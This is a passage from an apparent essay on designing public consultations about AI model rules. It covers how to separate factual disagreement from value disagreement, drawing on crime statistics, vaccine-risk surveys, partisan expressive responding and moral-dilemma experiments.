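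Putnam remarks that "crime" is a thick word too. Official statistics replace it with a list of countable offenses, but this still leaves many choices. For example, under a proposed rule that the assistant should correct people who say violent crime is rising, whether a person needs correcting can depend on which official figure the assistant uses.

The US government measures violent crime in two main ways. The FBI adds up the murders, rapes, robberies and aggravated (serious) assaults that police forces record, and estimates the numbers for forces that don't send complete data. The Bureau of Justice Statistics interviews a national sample of people aged 12 or older about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported. Its survey can't cover murder, because it interviews victims, but it covers simple assault, a less serious offense that the FBI's violent crime total leaves out.

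Between 2020 and 2024, the two measures moved in opposite directions. The violent offense rates in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) add up to 389.2 per 100,000 people in 2020 and 362.9 in 2024, a fall of 7 percent. In *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, Tapp and Coen (2025) report that the survey rate rose 42 percent, from 16.4 to 23.3 per 1,000. A supporter of the government of those years could quote the FBI figures and an opponent could quote the survey figures, and both would be quoting official data correctly.

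The measures can differ partly because victims often don't go to the police. In 2024, they reported only 11.2 of the 23.3 incidents per 1,000 people (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2025). Lohr (2025) warns in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that the survey's small sample and low response rate make it hard to draw conclusions about trends. Police data for 2024 showed a fall of about 5 percent in violent crime other than homicide, while the survey found no statistically significant change in serious violence.

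In 2025, the size of the fall in violent crime depended on which offenses were included. The FBI's rate fell by 9.7 percent, the largest drop in one year since its estimates began in 1936. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) found that violence excluding simple assault fell by 25 percent in the survey, from 9.9 to 7.4 per 1,000. The CBS News headline *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026) omitted the exclusion. Simple assault makes up about 70 percent of the violence in the survey. With it included, the rate fell from 28.7 to 25.7 per 1,000, a change too small to rule out chance.

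How a figure is expressed also matters. The radio station WHMI reported the FBI's calculation that a violent crime happened every 28.2 seconds in 2025. In a country of over 340 million people, that is about one recorded offense per 305 people in a year, which sounds less alarming. The table gives other pairs of accurate figures that could leave readers with different impressions.

| Choice | More reassuring figure | More worrying figure | Source |
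|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | The rate of aggravated assault fell from 257.6 to 238.0 per 100,000 between 2024 and 2025 | The 2025 rate was higher than in 2013, 2014 or 2015 | FBI |
| Place | Recorded rapes fell by 7.6 percent nationally in 2025 | They rose by 1.2 percent in cities of a million or more | FBI |
| Age group | The share of people aged 12 or older who were victims of violence was similar in 2023 and 2024 | Among those aged 12 to 17, the share rose from 1.45 to 1.95 percent | Tapp and Coen |
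| People or incidents | 1.45 percent of people were victims of violence in 2024 | There were 2.33 violent incidents per 100 people, because some were victims more than once | Tapp and Coen |

Some comparisons are wrong even when each figure is correct. The Bureau has redesigned its survey, and Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the new version picks up a lot more crime. For 2024, the old questions gave a rate of 23.3 violent incidents per 1,000 people and the new ones gave 28.7. Comparing the old figure for 2024 with the new figure for 2025, which was 25.7, would show a 10 percent rise, even though the rate fell when measured with the new questions in both years.

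A figure can also be accurate and irrelevant. In the opening message of the FBI's report, the bureau's director presents the 2025 numbers as evidence of the great work of the FBI and its partners. The numbers show how many offenses the police recorded, but not why there were fewer. They also give little information about crime on any one person's street. People who accept every figure may still disagree about which ones a debate on policing should consider, because one cares most about murder and another about how the police treat suspects.

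Crime statistics can still rule out some claims. One useful check is to recalculate a claim under several reasonable choices, such as which data source to use. "Serious violence fell in the United States in 2025" holds in both the police records and the survey, so an assistant could correct someone who denied it. "Violence fell between 2020 and 2024" holds in the police records but not in the survey, so the assistant would do better to give both figures and explain the difference.

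### Disagreement about what a word means

Two people can share all the relevant beliefs and values and still vote differently because they use a word differently. Suppose both know that a vaccine gives a third of children a sore arm and seriously injures one in a million, and neither minds the sore arms. If only one of them counts a sore arm as a side effect, they will disagree about whether the vaccine "often has side effects". They could settle this by agreeing on what counts as a side effect.

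Changes of definition can look like changes in the world. The FBI puts the rate of rape at 26.9 per 100,000 in 2012 and 36.5 in 2013, but in 2013 it began collecting data under a revised definition that no longer included the word "forcible". A reader who didn't know this might think rape had become a third more common in one year.

Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, make a broader distinction. People *diverge* when they reach different judgments about something, and they are *misaligned* when they represent it differently in their minds. Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking people how similar pairs of items are. For vaccines, they might ask about a sore arm and a rash, or a sore arm and a seizure. Misalignment covers more than the meanings of words, since two people may also have different ideas of how scientists develop vaccines.

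People can agree on something even when their underlying views differ. Early astronomers disagreed about whether the Earth or the Sun was at the center of the universe, but they made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. Similarly, nearly everyone might support a rule against "biased" answers while disagreeing about which answers are biased. This agreement, too, could break down once people saw what the assistant did.

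The same problem arises when people label training data. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, observe that labelers often disagree because they interpret material differently or have different expertise. Developers commonly keep only the majority's label, which erases the disagreement and may discard the judgment of the labelers who know most about the subject.

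Organizers can prevent much of this by putting a definition in the question, or by asking people to sort a few examples before they vote. But a definition won't always end the argument. Calling something a "violent crime" also condemns it, and someone who wants the term to include threats may want the law to treat threats more severely. If the two sides still disagree after each has used the other's definition, they probably disagree about more than the word.

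### Rewriting a mixed claim

Organizers can split many mixed claims into two sentences, one that can be checked and one that expresses a judgment. To write the first, they can ask what evidence would make the speaker withdraw the claim, then specify what to count, among whom, over what period and compared with what. The second covers whether the result is acceptable or what should follow from it. Voters can then respond to each one on its own. For comments that people have already submitted, organizers instead need a separate category for mixed claims.

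"This vaccine is safe" might become:

- **Measurable part:** "Within six weeks of vaccination, the vaccine causes a serious injury in about one child in a million."
- **Judgment:** "That risk is low enough to recommend the vaccine for healthy children."

The rewriting is incomplete. "Serious" needs a definition, such as "leading to a hospital stay or permanent disability." The judgment also depends on facts that the first sentence omits, above all how likely an unvaccinated child is to catch the disease and how dangerous it is. The organizers could add a sentence about each and specify how sure the researchers must be that the vaccine caused an injury before they count it, though if Rudner is right, any such standard involves a value judgment.

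Some voters may instead use "safe" to mean that they trust the people who tested the vaccine. Oktar and colleagues point out that more data on a vaccine's benefits may not persuade someone who thinks science is corrupt, but evidence that science is relatively unbiased might. Trust in the testers is also a belief that organizers can ask about, but a question about injury rates would miss it.

A crime claim such as "Violent crime is out of control" might become:

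- **Measurable part:** "The US police recorded more violent offenses per person in 2025 than in 2024."
- **Judgment:** "The present level of violent crime calls for much tougher measures."

The first sentence is false, since the rate fell from 362.9 to 327.6 per 100,000. Someone who learns this can still accept the second, because they may reasonably think that the 2025 total of about 1.12 million recorded offenses is far too many. The opposite claim, "Violent crime is no longer a serious problem", also mixes fact and value. The record fall supports its factual part but doesn't show that the remaining violence is tolerable.

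"Out of control" also suggests that the authorities are unable to reduce violence. Neither rewritten sentence covers this, and one year's fall is only weak evidence against it, since violence can fall for reasons unrelated to the authorities. The speaker may instead be thinking of their own neighborhood, where violence may have risen while the national rate fell. The organizers can show the speaker the two sentences and ask what is missing. If the speaker meant their neighborhood, the organizers need local figures.

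## Asking people what they believe

Organizers can ask each voter for a number, *p*, the probability of serious harm, and compare it with the best evidence. They would learn less by having people mark a measurable sentence true or false, such as "Within six weeks of vaccination, the vaccine causes a serious injury in about one child in a million." Someone who marks it false might think the rate is one in ten million or one in ten, and these beliefs would push a vote in opposite directions.

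### Writing the question

Some people give odd numbers when they can write any answer. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked Americans about economic statistics, and in 2008 about 10 percent gave answers such as an unemployment rate above 30 percent or a gas price in double digits. Very small rates are probably even harder to estimate. Organizers can avoid many odd answers by offering ranges, such as 1 to 10 children in a million or 11 to 100. The ranges should be narrow around any threshold that many voters share. In the four-group example, beliefs of 0.15 and 0.4 would both fall under "more than one in ten", but only 0.4 would lead a relaxed voter to support the warning.

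Each question should contain one claim. Someone who disagrees that "the vaccine injures many children and officials are hiding it" may doubt the injuries, the cover-up or both.

The question should also name the source and date that would settle it. Official figures can support either answer to "Did violent crime rise between 2020 and 2024?", but "Did US police record more violent offenses per person in 2024 than in 2020?" has only one correct answer.

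Researchers differ on whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Prior and colleagues left it out and encouraged people to guess, because people with certain personalities choose it more readily, which distorts comparisons of what people know. Leaving it out does more harm in a consultation, where a random guess then looks like a false belief. Organizers can offer the option, ask those who choose it for their best guess, and analyze those guesses separately.

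People who do give an answer may be more or less sure of it, so a confidence rating should follow. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes a study of political beliefs by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar that used a scale from "not at all sure" to "extremely sure".

### Answers that express loyalty

Even a well-written question can draw an *expressive answer*, which signals loyalty or feeling rather than a belief. The clearest case comes from January 2017, when Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration. Obama's crowd was plainly larger. The photographs had no names on them, and some participants only had to say which showed more people. According to Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, 15 percent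 of Trump voters picked the smaller crowd, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters and 3 percent of people who hadn't voted. At least some of those Trump voters were probably expressing loyalty rather than misjudging the picture.

Expressive answers would make a factual split look larger than it is. In the vaccine vote, 40 percent of voters say the probability of serious harm is 0.4, and all of them support the warning. Suppose a quarter of them privately accept the true figure of 0.02 and exaggerate because they want parents to take the danger seriously. They already support the warning at 0.02, so being told the true figure would not change their votes. The organizers would think correcting beliefs could remove up to 40 points of support, when it could remove at most 30.

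Voting seems to encourage people to answer out of party loyalty. Malka and Adelman describe a 2016 experiment in which Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews asked 627 Democrats and Republicans factual questions about politics. Some answered alone and earned $1 for each correct answer. Others voted in groups of 5 or 25 and earned $1 only if the majority was right. The gap between the parties was about 5 percent of the answer scale for people answering alone and about 13 percent for those voting in groups. A single vote in a group of 25 rarely changes the result, so a loyal but wrong answer is unlikely to lose the voter the $1. The group voters were also less willing to pay for information that would help them.

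A consultation in which people vote on one another's statements resembles the group version, and no money is at stake. Organizers should therefore ask about beliefs in a separate questionnaire that each person answers alone, rather than put factual claims to a vote.

### Paying for correct answers

Political scientists have tried to measure expressive answers by offering some people money for correct ones. If those people disagree less than people who aren't offered money, some of the original disagreement wasn't a firm difference in belief.

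Prior and colleagues ran two such experiments on national samples, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five questions on subjects such as unemployment, the federal debt and gas prices, with a time limit to discourage looking things up. A randomly chosen group earned $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. George W. Bush was president in both years, so Republicans had a reason to play down economic problems and Democrats to exaggerate them. Without payment, 39.6 percent of answers were wrong in the direction that suited the person's party and 28.1 percent were wrong in the other direction, a gap of 11.5 points. With payment, the gap was 6.1 points.

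Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, measured the gap differently, as the distance between the average Democratic and Republican answers as a percentage of the answer scale. They kept only questions on which the parties differed to begin with. In their 2008 experiment, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift card. In spring 2012, each correct answer earned between 10 cents and $1, and some participants could also earn a smaller sum by choosing "don't know". That fall, they repeated the 2012 design with a single question, on how unemployment had changed in Obama's first term. The table gives the results. The figures for Bullock and colleagues are those Malka and Adelman report.

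| Experiment | What earned money | Gap without payment | Gap with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 and 2008 | Correct answers | 11.5 | 6.1 |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | Correct answers | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Bullock and colleagues, spring 2012 | Correct answers | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| Bullock and colleagues, spring 2012 | Correct answers and "don't know" | 14.5 | 2.8 |
| Bullock and colleagues, fall 2012 | Correct answers | 36.6 | 23.4 |
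| Bullock and colleagues, fall 2012 | Correct answers and "don't know" | 36.6 | 14.4 |

Much of the fall in the gap from 5.8 to 2.8 in spring 2012 comes from the scoring. Nearly half the participants with the option chose "don't know", which the researchers scored as neutral. If half the answers become neutral and the rest keep a gap of 5.8, the overall gap is 2.9. The number of people who chose "don't know" is still informative. It paid between 20 and 33 percent as much as a correct answer, so someone who only wanted to earn money should have chosen it only if their best answer was less likely than that to be right.

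A consultation might not need to pay anyone. In 2008, Prior and colleagues gave another group a message instead of money. It said that the questions had right and wrong answers and asked people, in red type, to be as accurate as they could. The partisan gap was 3.4 points in this group, 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 in the group with neither. The message barely changed how often people answered correctly, which was 33.5 percent of the time with it and 33.2 percent without it. The gap shrank because people made fewer errors that suited their party and more that didn't. Bullock and colleagues also tried an appeal for accuracy, and it had no effect on the gap. An appeal costs almost nothing, so it is worth including, but organizers shouldn't assume it has worked.

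Prior and colleagues also found that the gap was somewhat wider when the questions mentioned President Bush. Money and the message narrowed that gap only about half as much as they did when he wasn't mentioned. Both differences could be due to chance. Still, a belief question rarely needs a politician's name, and leaving it out is easy.

### Smaller effects on contested subjects

Payment had a smaller effect in later experiments. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) had participants choose a news article on a subject before answering a question about it. According to Dolan, 2,700 people judged statements that suited one party or the other, such as "Millions of illegal votes were cast in the 2016 presidential election" and "Forty percent of firearm sales in the U.S. occur without a background check". Payment reduced the gap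 between the parties only slightly and didn't change which news sources people chose.

The same design produced a similar result for COVID-19, the subject closest to the vaccine example. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* reports a survey of 1,447 Democrats and Republicans in July 2020. Democrats were more likely to know that scientists did not generally agree that hydroxychloroquine could treat the virus. Republicans were more likely to know that several Western European countries then had more deaths per person than the United States. On average, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who answered correctly differed by 29 points. A payment of 25 cents raised the share of correct answers by 1 point, which could be due to chance, and a payment of $1 raised it by 3.

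Payment improved accuracy by about as much in the COVID-19 survey as in the earlier work. When Prior and colleagues paid people, the share of correct answers rose by 4.2 points. The COVID-19 survey also asked about unemployment, immigrant crime, climate change, gun control and voter fraud, and payment raised the share on those questions by 4 to 5 points. But the parties were 32 points apart on the newer questions, so a similar gain made much less difference to the overall disagreement.

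The topic of the question probably matters too. Few people remember the size of the federal debt, so they have to work out an answer on the spot, and they can easily reason that the economy must be doing badly under a president they dislike. By July 2020, people had heard months of conflicting claims about the virus, and participants had also just read an article from a source they had picked. They had less need to do that. Researchers haven't varied the topic, the reading and the payment separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

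Graham and Yair (2023) find robust evidence of expressive answering in some cases but not in others. Across 44 American studies that used payment or other methods to discourage it, the gap between the parties shrank by about a quarter on average.

*Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024) used several tests, including requests for honesty and chances to bet on related predictions, to check whether people who endorsed the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election believed it. Nearly all of them appeared to. Adam Berinsky had earlier found the same for rumors on both sides. Malka and Adelman report that 22 percent of Democrats said the Bush administration was behind the September 11 attacks, and 19 percent still did when Berinsky told them to set their feelings aside. Among Republicans, 32 percent said that Obama was a Muslim without that instruction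 and 34 percent said so with it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### Knowing what a theory says

People can also know what scientists think and not accept it. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how group identity shapes views of science, compared two versions of a true-or-false question about evolution, and Reason's *Belief in Creationism Doesn't Necessarily Mean You Don't Understand How Science Works* reports the results. When the statement was that human beings developed from earlier species of animals, 55 percent of Americans said "true". When it began with "According to the theory of evolution", 81 percent did. About a quarter of the public seems to know that this claim is part of the theory but won't call it true.

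Kahan's explanation is that the plain question mixes knowledge with identity. If it measured only knowledge, people who understood science better should have been more likely to answer "true", however religious they were. Instead, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cognitive reflection and "belief in" evolution* reports that belief in evolution rises with understanding of science among less religious people and falls among more religious people. The project's *Weekend update* adds that people who say they believe in evolution are no more likely than others to answer correctly about natural selection or random mutation. Kahan concluded that the answer reflects people's identity rather than their knowledge.

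The answer can still be sincere. A religious person who says that humans did not develop from earlier animals may believe it and also be expressing a religious identity. With the longer wording, this person's disagreement no longer appears in the results, though they still disagree.

Vote organizers need to ask people both what the official figure is and what they believe the true figure is. A parent may know that the health agency reports one serious injury in a million but believe that the true number is a thousand times higher. If the organizers ask only what the agency reports, this parent will look fully informed, and the organizers will attribute the parent's support for the warning to values. If they ask only for the parent's own estimate, they can't tell whether the parent has never heard the official figure or has heard it and doesn't trust it.

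Paying for correct answers has the same weakness as the longer wording, because people who distrust the agency can earn the money by reporting its figure even if they don't believe it.

### Performance, belief or guesswork

The experiments leave three explanations for why people with different loyalties give different factual answers. They may be showing support for their side rather than saying what they believe, they may sincerely disagree, or they may not know and guess the answer that suits them.

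The photographs of the crowds are good evidence that some participants were pretending, because they had the answer in front of them. The payment experiments are weaker evidence, because money can also make people think harder. In an experiment that Malka and Adelman describe, Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood showed people a table of data on whether banning concealed handguns went with more or less crime. When the table contradicted them, 41 percent of people who opposed carrying concealed guns read it correctly, and a payment of 10 cents raised this to 57 percent. Some may have stopped pretending, but others may have looked at the table again. Supporters of concealed carry didn't improve. On the minimum wage, it was opponents of an increase who read unwelcome data better when paid, with correct readings rising from 62 to 70 percent.

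Guessing explains a lot of the disagreement over statistics. Fewer than 3 percent of people in the 2004 survey could estimate the poverty rate to within one percentage point. The appeal for accuracy in 2008 evened out people's errors without reducing them, as we would expect if many had been guessing and began to guess less one-sidedly. Graham argues in *Trump's Big Lie* that polls exaggerate belief in misinformation on most issues, partly because many people endorse a false claim that only sounds plausible to them. But people don't always think of themselves as guessing. In fall 2012, only 9 percent took the money offered for answering "don't know" to the question about unemployment under Obama.

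On prominent controversies such as election fraud, sincere belief best explains people's answers, though they don't always hold that belief firmly. Those who believed the 2020 fraud claim were evenly split between people who were confident and people who found it plausible but weren't deeply convinced. A true-or-false question would count both groups as the same, which is the main reason to ask for a confidence rating.

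A new vaccine could fall anywhere along this range. If few people have heard of it, most answers about its injury rate will be guesses. If politicians have spent months arguing about it, many answers will be real beliefs, and some people will exaggerate. Prior and colleagues also suggest that people may know an inconvenient fact and ignore it when making a judgment. A voter's honest estimate of the harm may then have little effect on their vote. Organizers can find that out only by giving people the facts and asking them to vote again.

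### Belief questions for the vaccine vote

For the rule that the assistant should lead with a warning about serious side effects, the questionnaire could begin: "Research can check the answers to most of these questions. Please be as accurate as possible, and give your own view even if it differs from what officials say. It is fine not to know." The questions might be:

1. "Out of every million children who get this vaccine, how many do you think suffer a serious injury because of it within six weeks? A serious injury is one that leads to a hospital stay or permanent disability." (Fewer than 1; 1 to 10; 11 to 100; 101 to 1,000; 1,001 to 10,000; 10,001 to 100,000; more than 100,000; don't know)
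2. "Out of every million children who don't get the vaccine, how many do you think will suffer a serious injury from the disease before they turn five?" (Same answers)
3. "Suppose a trial compared two versions of the assistant, one that gives the warning first and one that gives it last. Out of every 100 parents, how many would have their child vaccinated after seeing the warning first, compared with seeing it last?" (At least 10 fewer; 1 to 9 fewer; about the same; 1 to 9 more; at least 10 more; don't know)
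4. "What injury rate does the health agency give in its latest safety report on this vaccine?" (Same answers as question 1)
5. "If the people who tested this vaccine had found that it caused serious injuries, how likely is it that they would have told the public?" (0 to 100 percent; don't know)

A confidence rating should follow each of the first three questions, and anyone who answers "don't know" to one of them should get a chance to guess. The question about the agency's report comes after the participant's own estimates so that people don't copy the official figure. No published figure can settle whether the testers are honest, but the answers to that question help explain why someone might know the agency's figure and reject it.

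The organizers also have to decide whether to ask these questions before or after the vote. Thinking about injury rates first may change how people vote. If they vote first, they may adjust their estimates to justify their vote. Putting the questions first for a random half of participants would show whether the order matters.

Five questions and three confidence ratings are a lot to ask about one rule, and a consultation may produce hundreds of proposals. It makes sense to ask them only about proposals that could become policy and that plainly depend on a disputed fact, and to ask only a random sample of the voters.

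## Asking people what they value when the facts are held fixed

A *fixed-fact question* tells people to assume a stated fact and asks what they want. For the vaccine vote, organizers could ask, "Suppose large studies found one serious reaction per million doses. Should the assistant still lead with a warning?" Voters who accept the figure all have the same *p*, so if they still disagree, the most likely reason is that their thresholds differ.

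Pollsters sometimes ask questions like this. The Death Penalty Information Center's *PUBLIC OPINION* (2025) reports a Harris Poll from December 2003 in which 69 percent of Americans supported the death penalty, but only 37 percent said they would still support it if they thought "quite a substantial number" of the people found guilty of murder were innocent. For nearly half of the supporters, then, support depended on a belief about the courts. But "quite a substantial number" could mean one conviction in a thousand or one in five. People who imagined different figures were answering different questions, so it is better to give a number.

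### Asking again with the opposite fact

A voter who rejects the warning at one injury in a million may think that this is too rare to mention first, or may dislike opening with a warning at any rate. To tell these apart, organizers can ask the same question again with a much higher rate, such as one in 10,000. The two answers sort people into three main groups:

- People who follow the evidence want the warning at the high rate but not at the low one.
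- Some people want the warning either way.
- Others reject it either way.

"Either way" covers only the two rates in the questions. Someone who rejects the warning at one in 10,000 might still want it at one in 100. In the threshold model, this person's threshold is above one in 10,000. Someone who wants the warning either way has a threshold below one in a million, and people who follow the evidence have thresholds between those two rates.

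A few people will want the warning at the low rate but not at the high one. Some of them will have misread a question, but others may have a sensible reason. For example, a voter may expect a one-in-a-million risk to reassure parents and a one-in-10,000 risk to frighten them, and so want the assistant to open with the risk only when it is tiny. Organizers have to ask these people why they answered as they did.

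Asking half the sample about each rate would give the total support at each rate but not the size of the groups. If support were 30 percent at the low rate and 70 percent at the high one, the people who follow the evidence could make up anything from 40 to 70 percent of voters, depending on how many people gave the reverse pattern.

Another shortcut is to ask people whether their answer depends on the facts. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) used a questionnaire in which people say whether each of 13 kinds of behavior, such as torture, is never permissible, permissible if it does more good than harm, or obligatory if it does more good than harm. A version for the vaccine vote could offer "always lead with the warning", "only if serious injuries are common enough" and "never". This takes one question instead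 of two, but people may not know how they would react to a particular number until they see it.

### Finding the threshold

Two rates show roughly where a person's threshold is, and a series of trade-offs can show it more exactly. *Trolley Problems Reimagined* (Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues) describes experiments on when people think it is right to kill someone to save others. In one, a man could stop a terrorist attack from killing two people, but only by a plan that would certainly kill a bystander. Participants were about evenly split on whether he should do it. Most were confident that he should when the plan would save 100 people instead of two, and most were confident that he should not when it would kill 99 people to save 100.

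Psychologists had usually asked only about killing one person to save five, and took a "no" to mean that the respondent put rights above consequences. The answers about Harry suggest that many people give rights a lot of weight but not unlimited weight. Similarly, a voter who wants the vaccine warning first because parents have a right to know might give up that preference if enough children would otherwise catch the disease. A single question would not reveal this.

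The ratio of deaths to lives saved mattered more than the difference between them. Participants gave almost the same average answer for killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200. When the researchers replaced a certain death with, for example, a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people, the answers still depended on the expected ratio. This suggests that answers to a trade-off question won't depend much on whether it describes ten children or a thousand, as long as the ratio is the same.

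These are averages, and individuals may treat risk differently. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people to choose between rescuing more people with a lower chance of success and rescuing fewer with a higher chance, and found that their preferences varied widely. Two voters could therefore agree on every probability, and on how bad each outcome is, and still disagree about whether to take the risk. This would be a value disagreement, since no study of the vaccine could settle it.

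### Varying stated outcomes at random

In a *vignette experiment*, people respond to short descriptions whose details researchers vary at random. In a *conjoint experiment*, researchers vary several details at once to estimate how much each one affects people's responses.

The best-known example about AI is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, and swerving would kill the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The dilemmas came in sessions of 13 and varied in nine features, including the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally.

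Averaged over all the other features, visitors spared younger characters 49 percentage points more often than older ones. They also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Every visitor saw the outcomes stated as certain, so if visitors accepted them, the difference between countries can't come from different predictions about who would survive.

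Awad and colleagues admit that some outcomes are technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. One of the researchers, Azim Shariff, told Inside Science that similar trade-offs appear over millions of journeys, because a car's position on the road affects whether more cyclists or more passengers die. Similarly, whether an assistant leads with a warning will make no difference to most families, but over millions of conversations it may change how many children get the vaccine.

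Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the format of the Moral Machine experiment produced the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. Visitors had to choose which group to spare and could not say that age or wealth should not matter. Forcing people to choose between two rules for an assistant could mislead in the same way, so organizers should let people say that they have no preference.

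A conjoint question for the vaccine vote could read: "Suppose the vaccine seriously injures 1 child in [a million / 100,000 / 10,000], the disease seriously injures 1 in [100 / 10,000] unvaccinated children, and reading the warning first leads [no parents / 1 parent in 1,000 / 1 parent in 100] to skip the vaccine. Should the assistant lead with the warning?" There are 18 combinations, but each participant would need to see only a few. The results would show which facts matter most to the public as a whole, but not to each participant, because hardly anyone would see two versions that differed only in the injury rate.

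### Fixed-fact questions for the vaccine vote

The questionnaire could begin: "The next questions describe possible study results. Some may differ from what you believe, but please answer as if they were true. In every case, the disease seriously injures 1 in 100 children who don't get the vaccine. Out of every 1,000 parents who would otherwise have vaccinated, 1 decides not to after reading the warning first. The assistant always mentions serious side effects somewhere in its answer." Organizers should replace these figures with the best available ones. The questions might be:

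1. "Suppose large studies found that the vaccine seriously injures 1 child in a million. Should the assistant lead with a warning about serious side effects?" (Yes; no; no preference)
2. "What injury rate did you have in mind when you answered?" (Fewer than 1 in a million; about 1 in a million; about 1 in 100,000; about 1 in 10,000; more than that)
3. "How carefully do you think researchers tested this vaccine before its release?" (Very; fairly; not very; not at all; don't know)
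4. "Suppose the studies had instead found that the vaccine seriously injures 1 child in 10,000. Should the assistant lead with the warning?" (Yes; no; no preference)
5. "What is the lowest injury rate at which the assistant should lead with the warning?" (Any rate, however low; 1 in a million; 1 in 100,000; 1 in 10,000; 1 in 1,000; it should never lead with the warning)
6. "Suppose the vaccine seriously injures 100 children in a million, and leading with the warning gets all of them treated sooner. But some parents skip the vaccine after reading it. How many children in a million could suffer a serious injury from the disease as a result before you would want the warning moved to the end?" (None; 1; 10; 100; 1,000; any number; I wouldn't want the warning first in any case)
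7. "What is the main reason for your answers?" (Open answer)

The questions about the testing and the rate participants had in mind check whether they accepted the stated fact and what else they inferred from it. A random half of participants should see the rate of one in 10,000 first and answer these questions immediately afterward.

The trade-off question measures how much weight a person gives one harm relative to another. Someone who answers "10" would accept up to ten injuries from the disease to treat 100 children earlier, and so considers one such injury about as bad as ten delayed treatments. Organizers could combine these weights with experts' estimates of the facts, as researchers did in a dispute over police ammunition in Denver.

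Suppose 60 percent of the public voted for the warning, and their answers to the two fixed-fact questions were as follows. The figures are invented, and each is a percentage of all voters.

| Group | Warning at 1 in a million? | Warning at 1 in 10,000? | Share | Voted for | Voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | No | Yes | 45 | 32 | 13 |
| Want the warning either way | Yes | Yes | 25 | 25 | 0 |
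| Reject the warning either way | No | No | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Reverse pattern | Yes | No | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30 yes** | **70 yes** | **100** | **60** | **40** |

If the best evidence supports a rate of one in a million, the evidence-adjusted split is 30 to 70 against the warning. Of the warning's 60 supporters, 32 would not want it at that rate. They probably believe the vaccine is more dangerous than that, and their answers to the belief questions can confirm this. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the split would be 70 to 30 in favor.

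Half of the voters gave the same answer at both rates, with 25 percent of all voters on each side. If they accepted the stated facts, these two groups would still disagree whatever the true rate was within that range. Developers who treated the whole vote as a misunderstanding about vaccines would overlook these voters.

The people who follow the evidence may also disagree among themselves about values. Suppose 20 of the 45 want the warning once the injury rate reaches one in 100,000, and the other 25 only once it reaches one in 10,000. Support at one in 100,000 would then be between 45 and 50 percent, depending on how the people with the reverse pattern answer. Most of the public would therefore accept having the assistant lead with the warning only if the injury rate reaches one in 10,000, a rule that a single yes-or-no vote on the warning could not have produced.

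### When people don't accept the stated fact

Separating factual from value disagreement this way depends on people using the figure in the question. But Nelkin and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Arseny Ryazanov and others as evidence that people told that an outcome is certain often substitute their own, lower probability.

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, found the same with two stories. In one, the participant was driving a truck toward a stopped car with five people inside and could swerve into a bystander instead. In the other, a gangster would shoot five hostages unless the participant pushed an innocent companion off a cliff. In their second experiment, with 401 people, the instructions for both stories said that the five would not die if the participant sacrificed the other person. On average, participants put the chance that the sacrifice would save the five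 at about 74 percent in the truck story and only about 40 percent in the hostage story, perhaps because they didn't trust the gangster.

People did not seem to be using their estimates to excuse choices they had already made. The estimates were similar whether people gave them before or after choosing, and when a harmless third option meant that nobody had to justify a sacrifice. About three-quarters of people would sacrifice the bystander in the truck story, while about four in ten would sacrifice the companion in the hostage story. Once the researchers accounted for the estimates, the remaining difference between the stories was small enough to be due to chance. A researcher who assumed that everyone accepted the instructions might have attributed the whole difference to a moral objection to pushing someone.

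Values still mattered. By their own estimates, nearly all the people who refused the sacrifice expected it to save more lives.

Wording can reduce the problem. Shou and colleagues had 84 people judge 18 dilemmas that used the word "will" to describe outcomes, but people rated the survival of the five people at risk as 100 percent certain only about 14 percent of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote "100% chance" for some participants and "will" for others. With "100% chance", 43 percent endorsed pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, compared with 36 percent with "will". Numbers are therefore better than words in a fixed-fact question, although people may still not believe them.

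In a consultation, people who reject the stated fact make the value split look larger than it is. Suppose 10 percent of voters said they want the warning either way only because they kept thinking of one injury in 10,000 when they read "1 child in a million". They belong with the voters whose answer depends on the evidence, and counting them there raises that group from 45 percent to 55. The share who want the warning either way falls from 25 percent to 15, and support for the warning at one in a million falls from 30 percent to 20. People on the other side can make the same mistake. Someone convinced that approved vaccines never cause serious harm may ignore the rate of one in 10,000 and appear to reject the warning whatever the facts.

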